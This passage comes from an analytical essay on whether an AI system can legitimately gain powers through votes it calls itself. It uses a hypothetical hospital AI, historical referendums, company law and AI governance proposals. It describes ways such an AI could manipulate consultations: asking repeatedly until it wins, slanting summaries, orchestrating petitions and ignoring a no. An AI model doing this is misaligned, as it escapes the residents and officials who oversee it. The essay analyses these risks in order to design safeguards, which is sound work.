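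Anthropic promised much less in its 2023 consultation on Claude's constitution, in which participants proposed and rated principles. Ovadya and colleagues rate it as arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic removed duplicates from the public's principles, altered them slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues think the exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would reject them, and level 3 with a binding commitment to adopt the result. Obsolete's complaint about company control is therefore accurate here, though the problem would be fairly easy to fix.

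In a February 2026 podcast interview quoted by Obsolete, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into the constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. Slowness is a reasonable objection to involving parliaments in every revision, but a much weaker objection to binding a company to the verdict of 1,000 people it has already assembled.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority can bind itself to a badly made decision, for example when participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, so they assess the quality of a process separately from its level. They place the Meta Oversight Board's binding rulings on individual posts at level 4, although the board wasn't designed to represent the public. The board's advice on general policy is at level 1, as are Meta's Community Forums, which are meant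 to be representative.

A city could also treat the two possible answers differently, because they are not equally good evidence of what residents think. A no to the hospital AI could be binding at once, while a yes could go to the council as advice. If the AI has influenced the question, the date and much of the information, and residents still refuse, their refusal is probably sincere, as it was in Chile, provided that enough of them voted. A yes in the same conditions might come from persuasion or from fear of losing a service. The drawback of this rule is that a mistaken no would hold a useful system at 10% for a while. A mistaken yes could do more harm, especially if the city couldn't take the powers back.

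## Asking cheaply, quickly and at very large scale

A national vote is expensive and takes months to arrange, so even a ruler who likes plebiscites can't hold one every week. This expense has protected voters, though nobody designed it to. The hospital AI already writes to residents about their appointments, so adding a question to those messages would cost almost nothing. Residents could then reconsider its powers far more often than voters can reconsider a government's, but the AI could also keep asking until it got a yes.

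### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose the AI asks for a larger share of the budget and support for the request averages 45%. Support varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 3 points, so it lies between 42% and 48% in about two weeks out of three. A majority requires support at least 5 points above the average, so a single vote on a random date would pass about 5% of the time.

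If the AI asks every week and acts on the first majority, it has about a 92% chance of winning at least one of the year's 52 votes. It doesn't need to forecast opinion, as someone choosing the date of a single vote would. If the city instead averages all 52 results, the average will be very close to 45% and the request will almost certainly fail, even though residents' opinions are the same.

These calculations treat each week as independent, but real opinion probably moves more slowly. If opinion changes only every four weeks, the AI has 13 separate chances in a year, and its request succeeds at least once 47% of the time. The table shows how often the request would succeed within a year under different rules.

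| Rule | Independent weeks | Moods that last four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on a random date | 5% | 5% |
| Weekly votes, first majority wins | 92% | 47% |
| Weekly votes, two majorities in a row win | 11% | 47% |
| Weekly votes, first result above 54.3% wins | 5% | 1% |
| Average of all 52 votes must exceed 50% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Requiring two majorities in a row helps only if opinion changes quickly. Raising the threshold works whether opinion changes quickly or slowly, but to set it, the city would have to know how much opinion varies. Averaging the 52 results is simpler and fails only if one mood lasts most of the year, because the results would then be nearly the same and their average little better than a single vote.

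Some of the variation could come from who happens to answer. If the AI polled 275 randomly chosen residents each week, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3 points even if nobody changed their mind. The weekly results would then be independent, and the 92% figure would apply. With 2,750 residents a week, the standard deviation would fall below 1 point and the AI would almost never see a majority. Asking more people therefore protects well against this kind of luck, but not against real changes of mood.

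The AI wouldn't need to wait a year, either. It could try 52 wordings in one afternoon, each on a different group of 275 residents. Even if the wording made no difference, there would be a 92% chance that at least one version got a majority. Anyone who saw only that version and its result would think the AI had won an ordinary poll. To judge that poll, the council would have to know how many times the AI had asked and what result it got each time.

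### The second votes in Denmark and Ireland

Governments have also repeated referendums after a no vote, though far less often. Danish voters rejected the European Union's Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it the next year. Irish voters did the same with both the Nice Treaty and, later, the Lisbon Treaty. These examples come from Atikcan (2015), *The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union*.

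| Treaty | First vote | Yes | Turnout | Second vote | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht (Denmark) | June 1992 | 49.3% | 83.1% | May 1993 | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| Nice (Ireland) | June 2001 | 46.1% | 34.8% | October 2002 | 62.9% | 49.5% |
| Lisbon (Ireland) | June 2008 | 46.6% | 53.1% | October 2009 | 67.1% | 59% |

Luck is a poor explanation for these reversals. In the hospital example, a second try raises the chance of a majority only from 5% to about 9%. In Denmark and Ireland the yes vote rose by 7 to 21 points, and each government had more than eleven months to change something.

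Atikcan interviewed 38 campaigners from both sides and found that the yes campaigns took the same two steps each time. They first got reassurances from the other EU countries on the subjects that had worried voters. Denmark got an agreement covering citizenship, the single currency, defence, and justice and home affairs. Ireland got a declaration on its military neutrality in 2002 and, in 2009, guarantees on subjects including tax, abortion and neutrality.

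These reassurances changed less than voters may have thought. The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca (2011), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, points out that none of them amended the rejected treaty. At most they were binding promises about how to interpret it, although the promise that Ireland would keep its member of the European Commission looks more like a real concession. Even so, 24% of the Danes who had voted no in 1992 thought that the second vote raised a new issue, and 40% of that group switched to yes. They made up only about a tenth of the no voters, but the no side had won by just 1.4 points.

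The yes campaigns then warned of worse consequences from a second no. Danish campaigners suggested that it would mean leaving the European Community, the EU's forerunner. Half of those who voted no in 1992 had said they would have voted yes if they had expected that outcome. In 2009, during a severe economic crisis, one Irish slogan was "Ruin versus Recovery". In the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the campaigns lowered the fallback, or at least voters' estimate of it. Before the second Nice vote, the Irish government also stopped an official commission from presenting the arguments for and against. Between the Lisbon votes, it closed a national forum that had held regular debates on Europe.

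Atikcan warns that nobody can firmly attribute the reversals to these strategies without surveys that followed the same voters through both campaigns. But the second votes clearly differed from the first in more than timing. That makes them easier to defend than asking the same question every week for 52 weeks, and it also gives critics more to object to.

The best defence of asking voters again after a no is that an EU treaty needs the approval of every member country, so one refusal blocks it for all. Richard Corbett, an EU official, asked Atikcan why 26 countries should be penalised because one had refused. De Búrca stresses that this veto explains the pressure on Denmark and Ireland. Norwegians rejected EU membership in 1972 and 1994, and nobody outside pressed Norway to reconsider, because its refusal did the existing members little harm. A city that refuses the hospital AI's request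 is in Norway's position, since other cities can still say yes.

Low turnout is another reason to ask again, and it could apply to the hospital AI. Only about a third of Irish voters took part in the first Nice vote, in 2001. In the second, in 2002, the yes vote rose from about 16% to 31% of the electorate, while the no vote went from about 19% to 18%. The first vote had probably missed many people who were willing to vote yes. But if the city accepted low turnout as a reason to rerun a no, it should also rerun a yes when turnout was low.

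Joe Higgins, a socialist member of the Irish parliament, objected to "making people vote until they deliver the right result for the establishment". In all three cases, people were asked to vote again after a no but not after a yes. The first-majority rule in the hospital example has the same fault, with many more rounds of asking.

Voters can gain from second votes too. Irish campaigners for a no vote had learned from the Nice Treaty that a refusal brought concessions, and in 2008 they told voters that rejecting the Lisbon Treaty would get them a better deal. Residents who expected the hospital AI to come back with a smaller request would have a good reason to refuse 70% now, but refusing helps them only if the next request is different. The city could let the AI ask again only for a substantially different share or after a fixed period, and let residents who regret a yes request another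 vote on the same terms.

### Permission that runs out

Voters who grant a power in a referendum usually can't withdraw it as easily as a patient can stop a treatment they agreed to, partly because another referendum would cost so much. Cheap consultation could remove that obstacle, which is the best argument for letting an AI consult the public often.

If each weekly vote set the hospital AI's powers for the following week only, then with average support of 45% the AI would hold the larger share for about two and a half weeks a year. The problem with the first-majority rule was therefore that only a yes vote had a lasting effect. Hospitals couldn't plan around a budget that changed every week, so any real grant would have to last longer, perhaps a year.

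An expiry date does little to limit the AI's power if the AI can start asking again as soon as its permission ends. It would wait about 20 weeks on average for a majority to come up by chance, then hold the power for 52 weeks. It would therefore have the larger share about 72% of the time, even though most residents were usually against it. If it could ask only once a year, it would have the larger share about 5% of the time. The city would have to limit how often the AI can ask as well as how long an answer lasts.

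Asking often is more useful for measuring opinion than for making the decision. If average support were 51%, a single annual vote would wrongly end the AI's permission about 37% of the time. The average of 52 independent weekly results would do so less than 1% of the time. The city could therefore ask every week and decide once a year. To avoid tiring people, it could ask 1,000 different residents each week, which in a city of 500,000 would mean asking each one about once every ten years.

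Residents might also want to object at a time of their own choosing. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent channel through which anyone affected by an AI system can report a problem. An administrator collects the reports, looks for patterns and acts when a pattern is serious enough. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body. US health agencies already collect reports of vaccine side effects in a similar way, but Dai and colleagues know of no widely used public channel of this kind for AI.

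Dai and colleagues want to use the reports to evaluate systems, and they don't discuss withdrawing a system's authority. People who send in complaints aren't a random sample, so the number of complaints can't show how many residents want to cut the hospital AI's share. But a surge of complaints could trigger a vote that the AI had not called, which would come close to letting people withdraw their consent when they like. Complaints can also get quick results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after releasing it, because users had posted examples of the model flattering them and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues add that this problem was easy to share on social media. A problem that affected only a few elderly patients might never become widely known.

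### When people answer in their own words

Anyone with access to the ballots can recount a yes-or-no vote. An AI can also ask people to explain what they want, which most would probably prefer. But someone then has to turn thousands of explanations into a result, and if the asker does this, it has a form of control that a yes-or-no vote doesn't give it.

Suppose 100 residents describe the role they want the hospital AI to have. Thirty say it should decide more of the budget, 25 say it may do so only if a doctor approves each decision, and 45 say it should not decide more at all. The AI could accurately report that 55% support a larger role for it, or that 70% oppose letting it decide more on its own. Even a careful reader who saw only one of these summaries would have no reason to suspect the other.

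In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted, and The Next Web, in *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, considered the claim plausible.

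Claude asked a fixed set of questions and made up its own follow-ups. It then sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories and picked out representative quotes, which humans checked for identifying details. The largest category, at 18.8%, was "professional excellence", or doing better work. But when Anthropic combined categories, about a third of people wanted more time, money or attention for other parts of their lives, and about a quarter wanted better work. Anthropic gives both descriptions, but an asker that wanted a particular answer could have given only one.

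Many people began by talking about productivity and moved on to family or leisure when Claude asked a follow-up question about what lay behind their answer. That may well have brought out what they really cared about. But a resident who says she wants shorter waiting times might also come to support a larger budget for the hospital AI if it asks her how to shorten them.

The interviews still aren't a plebiscite, because Anthropic asked people about their hopes and fears for AI and didn't ask for more authority. It also tells participants beforehand how it will use their answers, and says the findings help shape how it builds Claude.

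In earlier experiments, participants could criticise what the AI wrote on their behalf, a check that Anthropic's design lacked. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study of an AI mediator with more than 5,000 participants in the UK. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and showed the group the likely favourite. The members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and opinions within groups moved closer together.

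The people in those groups could judge whether the statement fairly described what they had said. Nobody can do that for 80,000 interviews. Approval also isn't the same as accuracy. Almost every resident would endorse a statement that the city should spend its health budget carefully and cut waiting times, but that statement wouldn't help the council decide who should control 40% of the money.

One of Tessler's co-authors, Michiel Bakker, has since suggested using AI models to write a constitution for AI that most people in the world would accept. In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore took up his idea in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She wants the heads of AI companies to use their models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. She acknowledges a problem with having models summarize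 the answers, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. It found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent and narrowed the range of moral views. She adds that if one company's model writes a single draft, nobody has an independent record to check it against. Several models debating each other would leave a better record, but a few companies would still control them all.

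A simpler check is to let other people summarise the answers. If the hospital AI had to hand over every answer with the names removed, a university could sort a random 400 of them by hand and estimate the share of residents in any category to within about 5 points. The AI could still slant its summary a little, but somebody would notice a larger slant.

### Answers that come before a debate

Critics of rushed votes worry about the speed of these consultations, and the first Danish vote, in 1992, shows why. Jørgen Ørstrøm Møller, of the Danish foreign ministry, told Atikcan that almost all the polls beforehand had pointed to a yes, and that the government's side realised only during the campaign that it might lose. An AI that had consulted every Dane in a week before the campaign would probably have reported that the country approved of the treaty.

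A debate doesn't always leave people better informed. Many Irish voters who rejected the Lisbon Treaty believed it would affect abortion law, which wasn't in the treaty. But 39% of those who voted no to the Nice Treaty in 2001 gave lack of information as their reason, compared with 14% when Ireland voted again the following year. A rushed question can therefore produce a mistaken no as well as a mistaken yes. People usually form their views on public questions with others, in unions, patients' groups and families, and that takes time. In the United States it took about ten years to agree on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, as patients and donors' families joined a discussion that doctors and scientists had dominated.

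Speed is much less of a problem when people are trying to stop something. OpenAI withdrew its ChatGPT update within a week, which was better than taking a month. The hospital AI could therefore accept complaints at any time, but a request to widen its powers would have to wait until opponents had time to organise. Landemore deals with the problem of speed by treating the fast consultation as provisional. It would produce an interim text within months, which people would then revise in online discussions moderated by AI. Citizens' assemblies and referendums would follow if there was time.

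### Who counts as the public

A national plebiscite uses a list of voters that usually predates the question, but an AI that consults people through its own service reaches only those who use it. Suppose 60% of a city's residents book appointments through the hospital AI, and 55% of them support its request, compared with 30% of the other residents. Support in the whole city is 45%, but a consultation through the booking system would find about 55% whether it asked 1,000 users or 100,000, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

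Anthropic has some evidence on how much AI users differ from everyone else. Besides interviewing Claude users, it commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, weighted to match the population and including people who don't use AI. The most common fear in the survey was job loss, which worried 64% of respondents (Anthropic, 2026). The most common worry in the interviews was that AI is unreliable. The comparison is rough because only the survey gave people a list of possible harms.

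A comparison within the survey is better evidence. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it at work. People who used AI daily both at work and at home also trusted AI companies more, and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, close to the 71% of all respondents. How misleading it is to consult only AI users therefore depends on the question, and questions about trust in AI are probably among the worst. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, and publishing every round would prevent it from choosing the one that suits it.

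The asker can also change the result by choosing which people vote together. Suppose three cities of equal size use the hospital AI, and support for its request is 65%, 60% and 40%. Separate votes give two yeses and a no, but a joint vote gives a 55% yes that binds all three. The dispute about the second European votes was partly about where to draw this boundary. De Búrca regrets that nobody took up a proposal to replace the separate national votes with one vote across the whole EU, which would have stopped a single country from blocking a treaty. There is a reasonable case for either boundary in Europe, but the hospital AI shouldn't choose the boundary for its own vote.

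The problem of unreached people is largest when the asker operates worldwide. Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. That is roughly one person in eight. Even the people an asker reaches are unevenly spread. Sim's *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* reports that 3,219 of Anthropic's interviewees, or 4%, were in the UK, which has less than 1% of the world's population. Landemore would break the results down by region so that a worldwide average didn't hide disagreement, but this would still leave out people who have no account.

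Landemore accepts that a text based on such answers would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is a good reason to keep a flawed text but a weaker reason to start with one, because the later corrections are a large part of why people now accept those constitutions. Women also won the vote by pressing parliaments, which had some reason to respond, whereas people left out of a worldwide consultation would have to press the companies that ran it. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 43% for independent experts.

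Her proposal does let a global citizens' assembly eventually ratify, amend or replace the interim text, and she wants the United Nations to convene the assembly so that the companies don't end up controlling the process. The weak point is that the later stages are slow and expensive and depend on governments, while the first needs only the companies. If the later stages never happened, the interim text could become permanent by default. One remedy would be an expiry date that the companies couldn't extend.

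## Whether the one who wants the power may call the vote

A short argument would settle the matter against the hospital AI whatever residents answered:

1. A vote makes a power legitimate only if whoever seeks the power did not control the vote.
2. An AI that calls a vote on its own powers controls that vote.
3. So a vote that an AI calls on its own powers can't make them legitimate.

If both premises are true, the AI's sincerity or a 90% majority would make no difference. The premise about control draws on an old legal rule that courts and company law have tested on people who wanted a yes vote. The premise that calling a vote amounts to controlling it is more doubtful, because somebody also has to write the question, inform the voters, count the answers and carry out the result.

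### The rule against judging one's own case

In most legal systems nobody may judge their own case. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company he had ruled for. The other judges didn't think the shares had influenced him, but the losing side had no way to be sure, and a court needs the trust of the people who lose.

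This reason fits the hospital AI well, because a city can't easily find out whether the AI has a stake in the answer, and it doesn't need to if the AI has no control over the vote. A similar point came up in June 2026, when Anthropic released its model Fable with restrictions that stopped outsiders from using it to develop advanced AI. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes a commenter who observed that a company sincerely worried about safety would often act exactly like one entrenching its own power. The article concludes that people should argue less about Anthropic's reasons and more about who decides.

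But the rule doesn't fit votes exactly. Residents decide the result, so even an AI that runs the whole vote isn't literally the judge. It is more like a litigant who picks the trial date, writes the question for the jury, supplies all the evidence and counts the jurors' votes. Nobody would trust that verdict. Still, nobody objects when a litigant merely brings the case, although litigants always want something. The rule is therefore a reason against an AI running the vote, but not against its calling one.

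The rule against judging one's own case also has exceptions. Legislators often set their own pay because nobody else has the authority to do it, and courts let a judge with an interest sit when every available judge has the same interest. Residents voting on their own hospitals are also judging their own case, but they are asked because they have an interest. The officials who control the other 90% of the health budget aren't neutral either, since they would lose money and influence after a yes. A city might find nobody without an interest, but it can still keep the party that stands to gain the power from calling the vote.

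### Askers who wanted a yes and got a valid one

A surgeon who recommends an operation usually wants to perform it and may earn a fee. She decides when to raise the subject, words the question and knows far more than the patient. The patient's consent is still normally valid, which looks like a counterexample to the premise about control.

The surgeon controls less than she seems to, though. The patient can see another surgeon, take a few weeks to think, or refuse and still receive other care. The surgeon also doesn't decide alone how much to disclose. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if other doctors wouldn't have mentioned it. Without those protections, the patient's agreement would not be valid consent.

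A patient's consent also covers only her own body. If 55 of every 100 residents vote to give the hospital AI a larger share, it gains control over the care of the other 45 as well, who have not agreed. The city can tell them that they lost a fair vote, but not if the AI that won also ran it. A vote therefore needs more protection from whoever asks the question than an individual's consent does.

Founding votes are harder to defend, because the people who write a constitution usually choose how to get it approved. *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* (McKay, 2023) describes how Massachusetts invented a form of referendum in 1779 to ratify its constitution. Town meetings voted on each clause and sent their records to the convention that had drafted the constitution, and the convention counted the votes. Each clause needed the approval of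 two-thirds of the voters. But the towns had considered their own amendments, so they did not all vote on the same text, and nobody can now tell whether every clause reached two-thirds.

The drafters of the United States constitution went further in 1787. Congress had asked them only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and any change required the agreement of all thirteen state legislatures. They wrote a new constitution instead and declared that it would take effect once special conventions in nine states had approved it. They also offered it for approval or rejection as a whole, and opponents who wanted a second convention to consider amendments never got one. James Madison, one of the drafters, argued in the *Federalist Papers* that the people's approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities", which is much the same claim that Louis-Napoléon made for his seven million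 votes.

Madison's claim is stronger because the drafters controlled little besides the text and the route to ratification. State legislatures called the conventions and set the dates, voters elected the delegates, and opponents campaigned openly in print. New York ratified by 30 votes to 27. Ratification gave the drafters no office, although several won one later. North Carolina and Rhode Island held out for more than a year.

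Rhode Island's eventual ratification is the least convincing part of the story. By 1790 the other twelve states had formed a government without it, and in May the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Rhode Island's convention ratified the constitution that month by 34 votes to 32. Rejection would by then have had much worse consequences, as happens when a setter can make the fallback worse. Most adults, including enslaved people and almost all women, also had no vote. Much of the constitution's present legitimacy comes from later amendments and elections rather than from the votes of 1787 to 1790.

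The drafters also had an excuse that the hospital AI lacks. Somebody has to make the first proposal for a new political system before that system exists to authorize it, whereas the city already has an elected council that can decide whether to hold a vote.

### What Delaware requires of a controlling owner

Company law often deals with people who ask for approval of something they would gain from. Delaware courts hear many disputes about shareholders with enough shares to control a company, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Such a shareholder may want to buy out the other owners, and he gains by paying them as little as possible. He may propose the deal, but unless he accepts safeguards, he may have to prove to a judge that the price and the process were fair.

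In the leading case, *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the investor Ronald Perelman's firm owned about 43% of a company's shares and offered to buy the rest. The firm agreed from the start that a committee of independent directors could reject the deal, and that the deal also needed votes from a majority of the shares the firm didn't own. The committee negotiated the price up from $24 to $25 a share, and holders of about 65% of those shares voted yes. The Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should generally accept a deal with both safeguards. The committee must be free to choose its own advisers and to reject the offer definitively, and the vote must be informed and free of coercion. The buyer must also accept both conditions at the outset, so that he can't offer a vote later in return for a lower price.

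In March 2025 Delaware's legislature relaxed these requirements. A buyout still needs both safeguards, but for most other deals with a controlling owner one is now enough. The new law also requires a majority of the votes the other owners cast, instead of a majority of all the shares they hold. Suppose the controlling owner has 43 of 100 shares and the others have 57. Under the 2014 rule, 29 of the 57 had to vote yes. If only 30 of the 57 vote, 16 yes votes are now enough. The legislature acted after several large companies had left Delaware or threatened to. A company that supplied AI to many cities could put similar pressure on any city that made its votes hard to win.

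Residents would need at least as much protection as Delaware gave shareholders in 2014, because they can't sell their stake in the city's hospitals if they dislike the new arrangement, as shareholders can. An outside valuer can also estimate what a share is worth, but no market sets a price on control over cancer care.

The surgeon, the drafters and Perelman all started the process and wanted a yes. The answers they got deserve respect to the extent that someone else controlled the rest of it. The Rhode Island vote deserves the least, because the side asking could punish a refusal. The problem is therefore control over the process, and proposing is not wrong in itself. When the hospital AI acts alone, calling a vote does amount to controlling it, because the AI also does everything else. That would not be true of an AI that could start a vote but had no say in the question, the evidence or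 the count.

### Votes from above and votes from below

Some theorists give more weight to who starts the vote. McKay compares several traditions that claim to follow Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher of popular sovereignty. Two of them give opposite answers.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, at first saw plebiscites as a way for the people to acclaim a leader and identify with him. He thought acclamation expressed a united will and didn't depend on counting individual votes. On this view, the leader may properly choose the question because that is part of his role. Schmitt later became sceptical of plebiscites. McKay objects that plebiscites rarely offer a meaningful choice and can make citizens complicit when a government takes over their powers.

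The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician of the French Revolution, wanted citizens to be able to start votes against their representatives. His draft constitution of 1793, which France never adopted, contained a procedure called the "censure of the people". A citizen who wanted to change a law or challenge an official act would collect fifty signatures, which would show only that the request deserved attention. The local assembly would then have to meet the following Sunday to discuss it. A request that won support would pass to the district assemblies, then the regional ones, and finally the national legislature. If the legislature refused to consider it, every local assembly in the country would vote on the same question. If the assemblies disagreed with the legislature, voters would elect a new one.

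Cheneval and el-Wakil (2018), in *The Institutional Design of Referendums*, argue that referendums can benefit democracy when citizens initiate them and the results legally bind the government. Both conditions seem necessary. Facebook's scheme met the first, since users' comments triggered the votes, but the company could ignore the results when turnout was low, and it did.

This claim is about which referendums improve a democracy, and it doesn't follow that a vote started from above can never make a power legitimate. Irish governments write constitutional amendments and put them to voters, who sometimes reject them, and few people think the results worthless. But if only the asker can call a vote, it can also decline to call one, and good wording and honest counting can't fix that. Residents who wanted to cut the hospital AI's share from 10% to 5% might never get a vote if only the AI could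 call one.

An AI could also quite easily arrange a vote that appeared to come from the public. The hospital AI deals with thousands of residents a day and could find fifty supporters in an hour, draft their petition and remind them to sign it. Condorcet's assemblies would have made this harder because people had to turn up and hear objections before a request could go further. A city could get some of the same protection by requiring residents to collect signatures without the AI's booking system or messages.

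The date of a vote can also be set in advance. Several US state constitutions require a regular vote on whether to hold a constitutional convention, typically every nine to twenty years, according to McKay. Rousseau wanted the assembled people to vote on whether to keep the present form of government and on whether to leave its administration to those now in charge. These questions could pass for a ruler's plebiscite, but McKay points out that they protect the people only if the answer can really be no.

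Rousseau's pair of questions would suit the hospital AI. Residents could vote every few years on whether an AI should decide any of the budget, and separately on whether this system, from this company, should do it. With only one question, a resident who liked the idea but distrusted the company couldn't express both views. A regular vote is safe only if the city keeps enough staff to do the AI's work, since otherwise a no vote would again be too disruptive to choose.

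### Giving each task to someone else

If control is the fault, the remedy is to take it away from the asker one task at a time.

| Task | What the hospital AI could do with it | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the vote | Ask when it expects to win, ask until it wins, or never ask | The council, a residents' petition or a date fixed by law |
| Writing the question | Offer 70% against 10% and nothing in between | A panel of residents chosen by lot, which could add other options |
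| Informing voters | Design a trial that useless powers would often pass | Independent auditors with access to all the AI's records |
| Counting | Consult only its own users, or summarise their replies to suit itself | The city's electoral office, using its own list of voters |
| Carrying out the result | Go on spending after a no | City finance staff, through payment systems the AI doesn't run |

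The AI could keep the right to propose a vote. It may well be the first to notice that giving it more authority would shorten waiting times, and a city that stopped it from mentioning this would lose useful information. It could send the council a request with its reasons and its forecast of the result, and the council could publish both. The council would have to be willing to refuse sometimes, or the AI would again be deciding when votes are held.

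Officials could also misuse the power to call a vote by keeping a popular proposal off the ballot for years if the council or its staff feared losing money to the AI. This is a good reason to let residents call a vote by petition as well, so that neither the AI nor the people it would replace can block the question.

The division of tasks also fails if the separate bodies depend on the same system. A residents' panel that asked the hospital AI to draft its question would give the AI control of the wording again, and a panel that used another product from the same company might have the same problem. Most of the bodies in the table already exist in a typical city, so the extra cost would be small, apart from giving auditors enough skill and access to understand what the AI does.

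It matters who sets these bodies up. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that court-like procedures such as those of Meta's Oversight Board can improve how a company uses its power but can't explain why the company should have it. He therefore wants the rules for AI made in institutions that a community already accepts as authoritative. By legitimacy Abiri means public recognition, which this report calls perceived legitimacy, but his argument also applies to legitimacy itself. If the AI's supplier appointed the panel, the auditors and the vote counters, it would still be in charge even though others formally carried out all five tasks.

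### An AI that stands for election

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI gaining power through a vote that others call. He distinguishes "successionism", the view that AIs should replace people whatever people want, from "handoverism", the view that well-designed AIs in positions of control might serve people's interests. He finds handoverism plausible. In his example, Americans amend their constitution to let an AI run for president, and a perfectly aligned Claude 10 faces four human politicians in the 2028 election. It can't lie, has no wants of its own, consults wiser people where it is weak, and has policies closer to yours than any other candidate's. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it.

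This vote avoids most of the problems with a vote that the hospital AI calls for itself. The law fixes the date, rivals are on the ballot and the states count the votes. Voters also lose little by voting no, because somebody else becomes president. If voters chose Claude 10 under these conditions, their yes would be much better evidence of what they wanted than a yes in any consultation an AI started itself.

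Two problems of control remain. The first is that an AI candidate that argues better than any person could win because of that skill, and Alexander worries about elections fought with AI-written propaganda. The second is removal. An elected president who refused to leave would need soldiers to obey, and Alexander expects AI systems to replace many soldiers. He would have them aligned to democracy and not to any person. Whether voters could dismiss an AI president would then depend on other AI systems working as intended, so the country would already have entrusted a great deal to AI before it voted on the decisions.

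Alexander also stipulates that Claude 10 is better than its rivals in every measurable way. Real voters would have to find out whether that was true, and winning the election wouldn't show it. They might reasonably want evidence of how it performed in smaller offices first.

He argues that the state provides services, such as public order and redistribution, so there is nothing wrong with automating it if a machine does the job better. Amodei disagrees, writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). This is a strong objection to an AI that takes power because it governs well. It is weaker against an AI that wins a free election and leaves when it loses the next one, since that would not be an autocracy. Amodei would presumably still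 object, because he wants people to go on making the political decisions, but he would then need a reason to overrule voters who had freely chosen otherwise.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A government could let members of the public choose the rules an AI follows, instead of letting the AI stand for office. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models. AI companies and research organisations could submit drafts, as could members of the public whose drafts had 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions.

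Here the process starts on a timetable and citizens make the choice, so no company can call a vote at a time that suits it. Enforcement is also fairly strong because federal contracts are valuable, although a company could decline them and train its models as it liked.

The companies would keep some influence over the question, because many of the drafts would be theirs and their experts would help write the training material. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check the drafts and test models trained on them. Its independence is uncertain. Transformer wrote in June 2026 that the national cyber director had reportedly asked the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Council would also need a way to reject every draft, which Frazier's sketch doesn't include. Without one, the Council can only choose among the drafts it is given. This is close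 to Obsolete's complaint that the industry asks people how they would adjust the technology and never whether it should exist.

An earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), went further and proposed that the public write the document. Citizens' assemblies, hearings and online consultations would produce it, and every advanced model used in the country would have to follow it. Companies would no longer control the options, but the process would be slower, and the people who merged thousands of contributions into one text would gain the influence over wording that the companies had lost. Under Frazier's proposal, citizens would at least know exactly which text they were approving.

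Neither proposal would decide how much power an AI should have. A model trained on a constitution that citizens had chosen might behave better when controlling 10% of a health budget, but their choice of constitution wouldn't entitle it to control 40%.

### The tests in Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude to judge whether power is legitimate. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Claude three tests for recognising illegitimate attempts to gain power. The first, on process, is whether people gain power by means widely accepted as fair, such as winning elections, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of the law. The second, on accountability, is whether courts, elections and a free press can still check the power. The third is whether people act openly or rely on concealment.

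These tests would easily catch the coup of 1851 but might not catch the hospital AI. If it announced its vote publicly, counted honestly and left the council able to dismiss it, it could claim to pass all three even though it had chosen to offer 70% against 10%. The process test would rule this out only if Claude considered a process designed by the winner unfair. Adding that explicitly would be useful.

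An AI that used the tests to approve its own powers would also be judging its own case. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, has a related but broader worry. Transformer quotes him as saying that seemingly innocuous choices in the constitution could give Claude great authority, "maybe even a mandate", to make ethical decisions about whom to grant power to.

The objection that an AI chooses who rules when it refuses to help someone seize power seems only partly right. Such a refusal usually leaves power where it was, as when a clerk won't falsify a count, and that is very different from choosing a new ruler. The objection is much stronger where refusing also decides the matter. Suppose two factions each claim to be the lawful city council and send the hospital AI conflicting orders. Whichever it obeys, and even if it obeys neither, it affects who governs. The city could reduce the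 problem by naming a court whose ruling the AI must follow.

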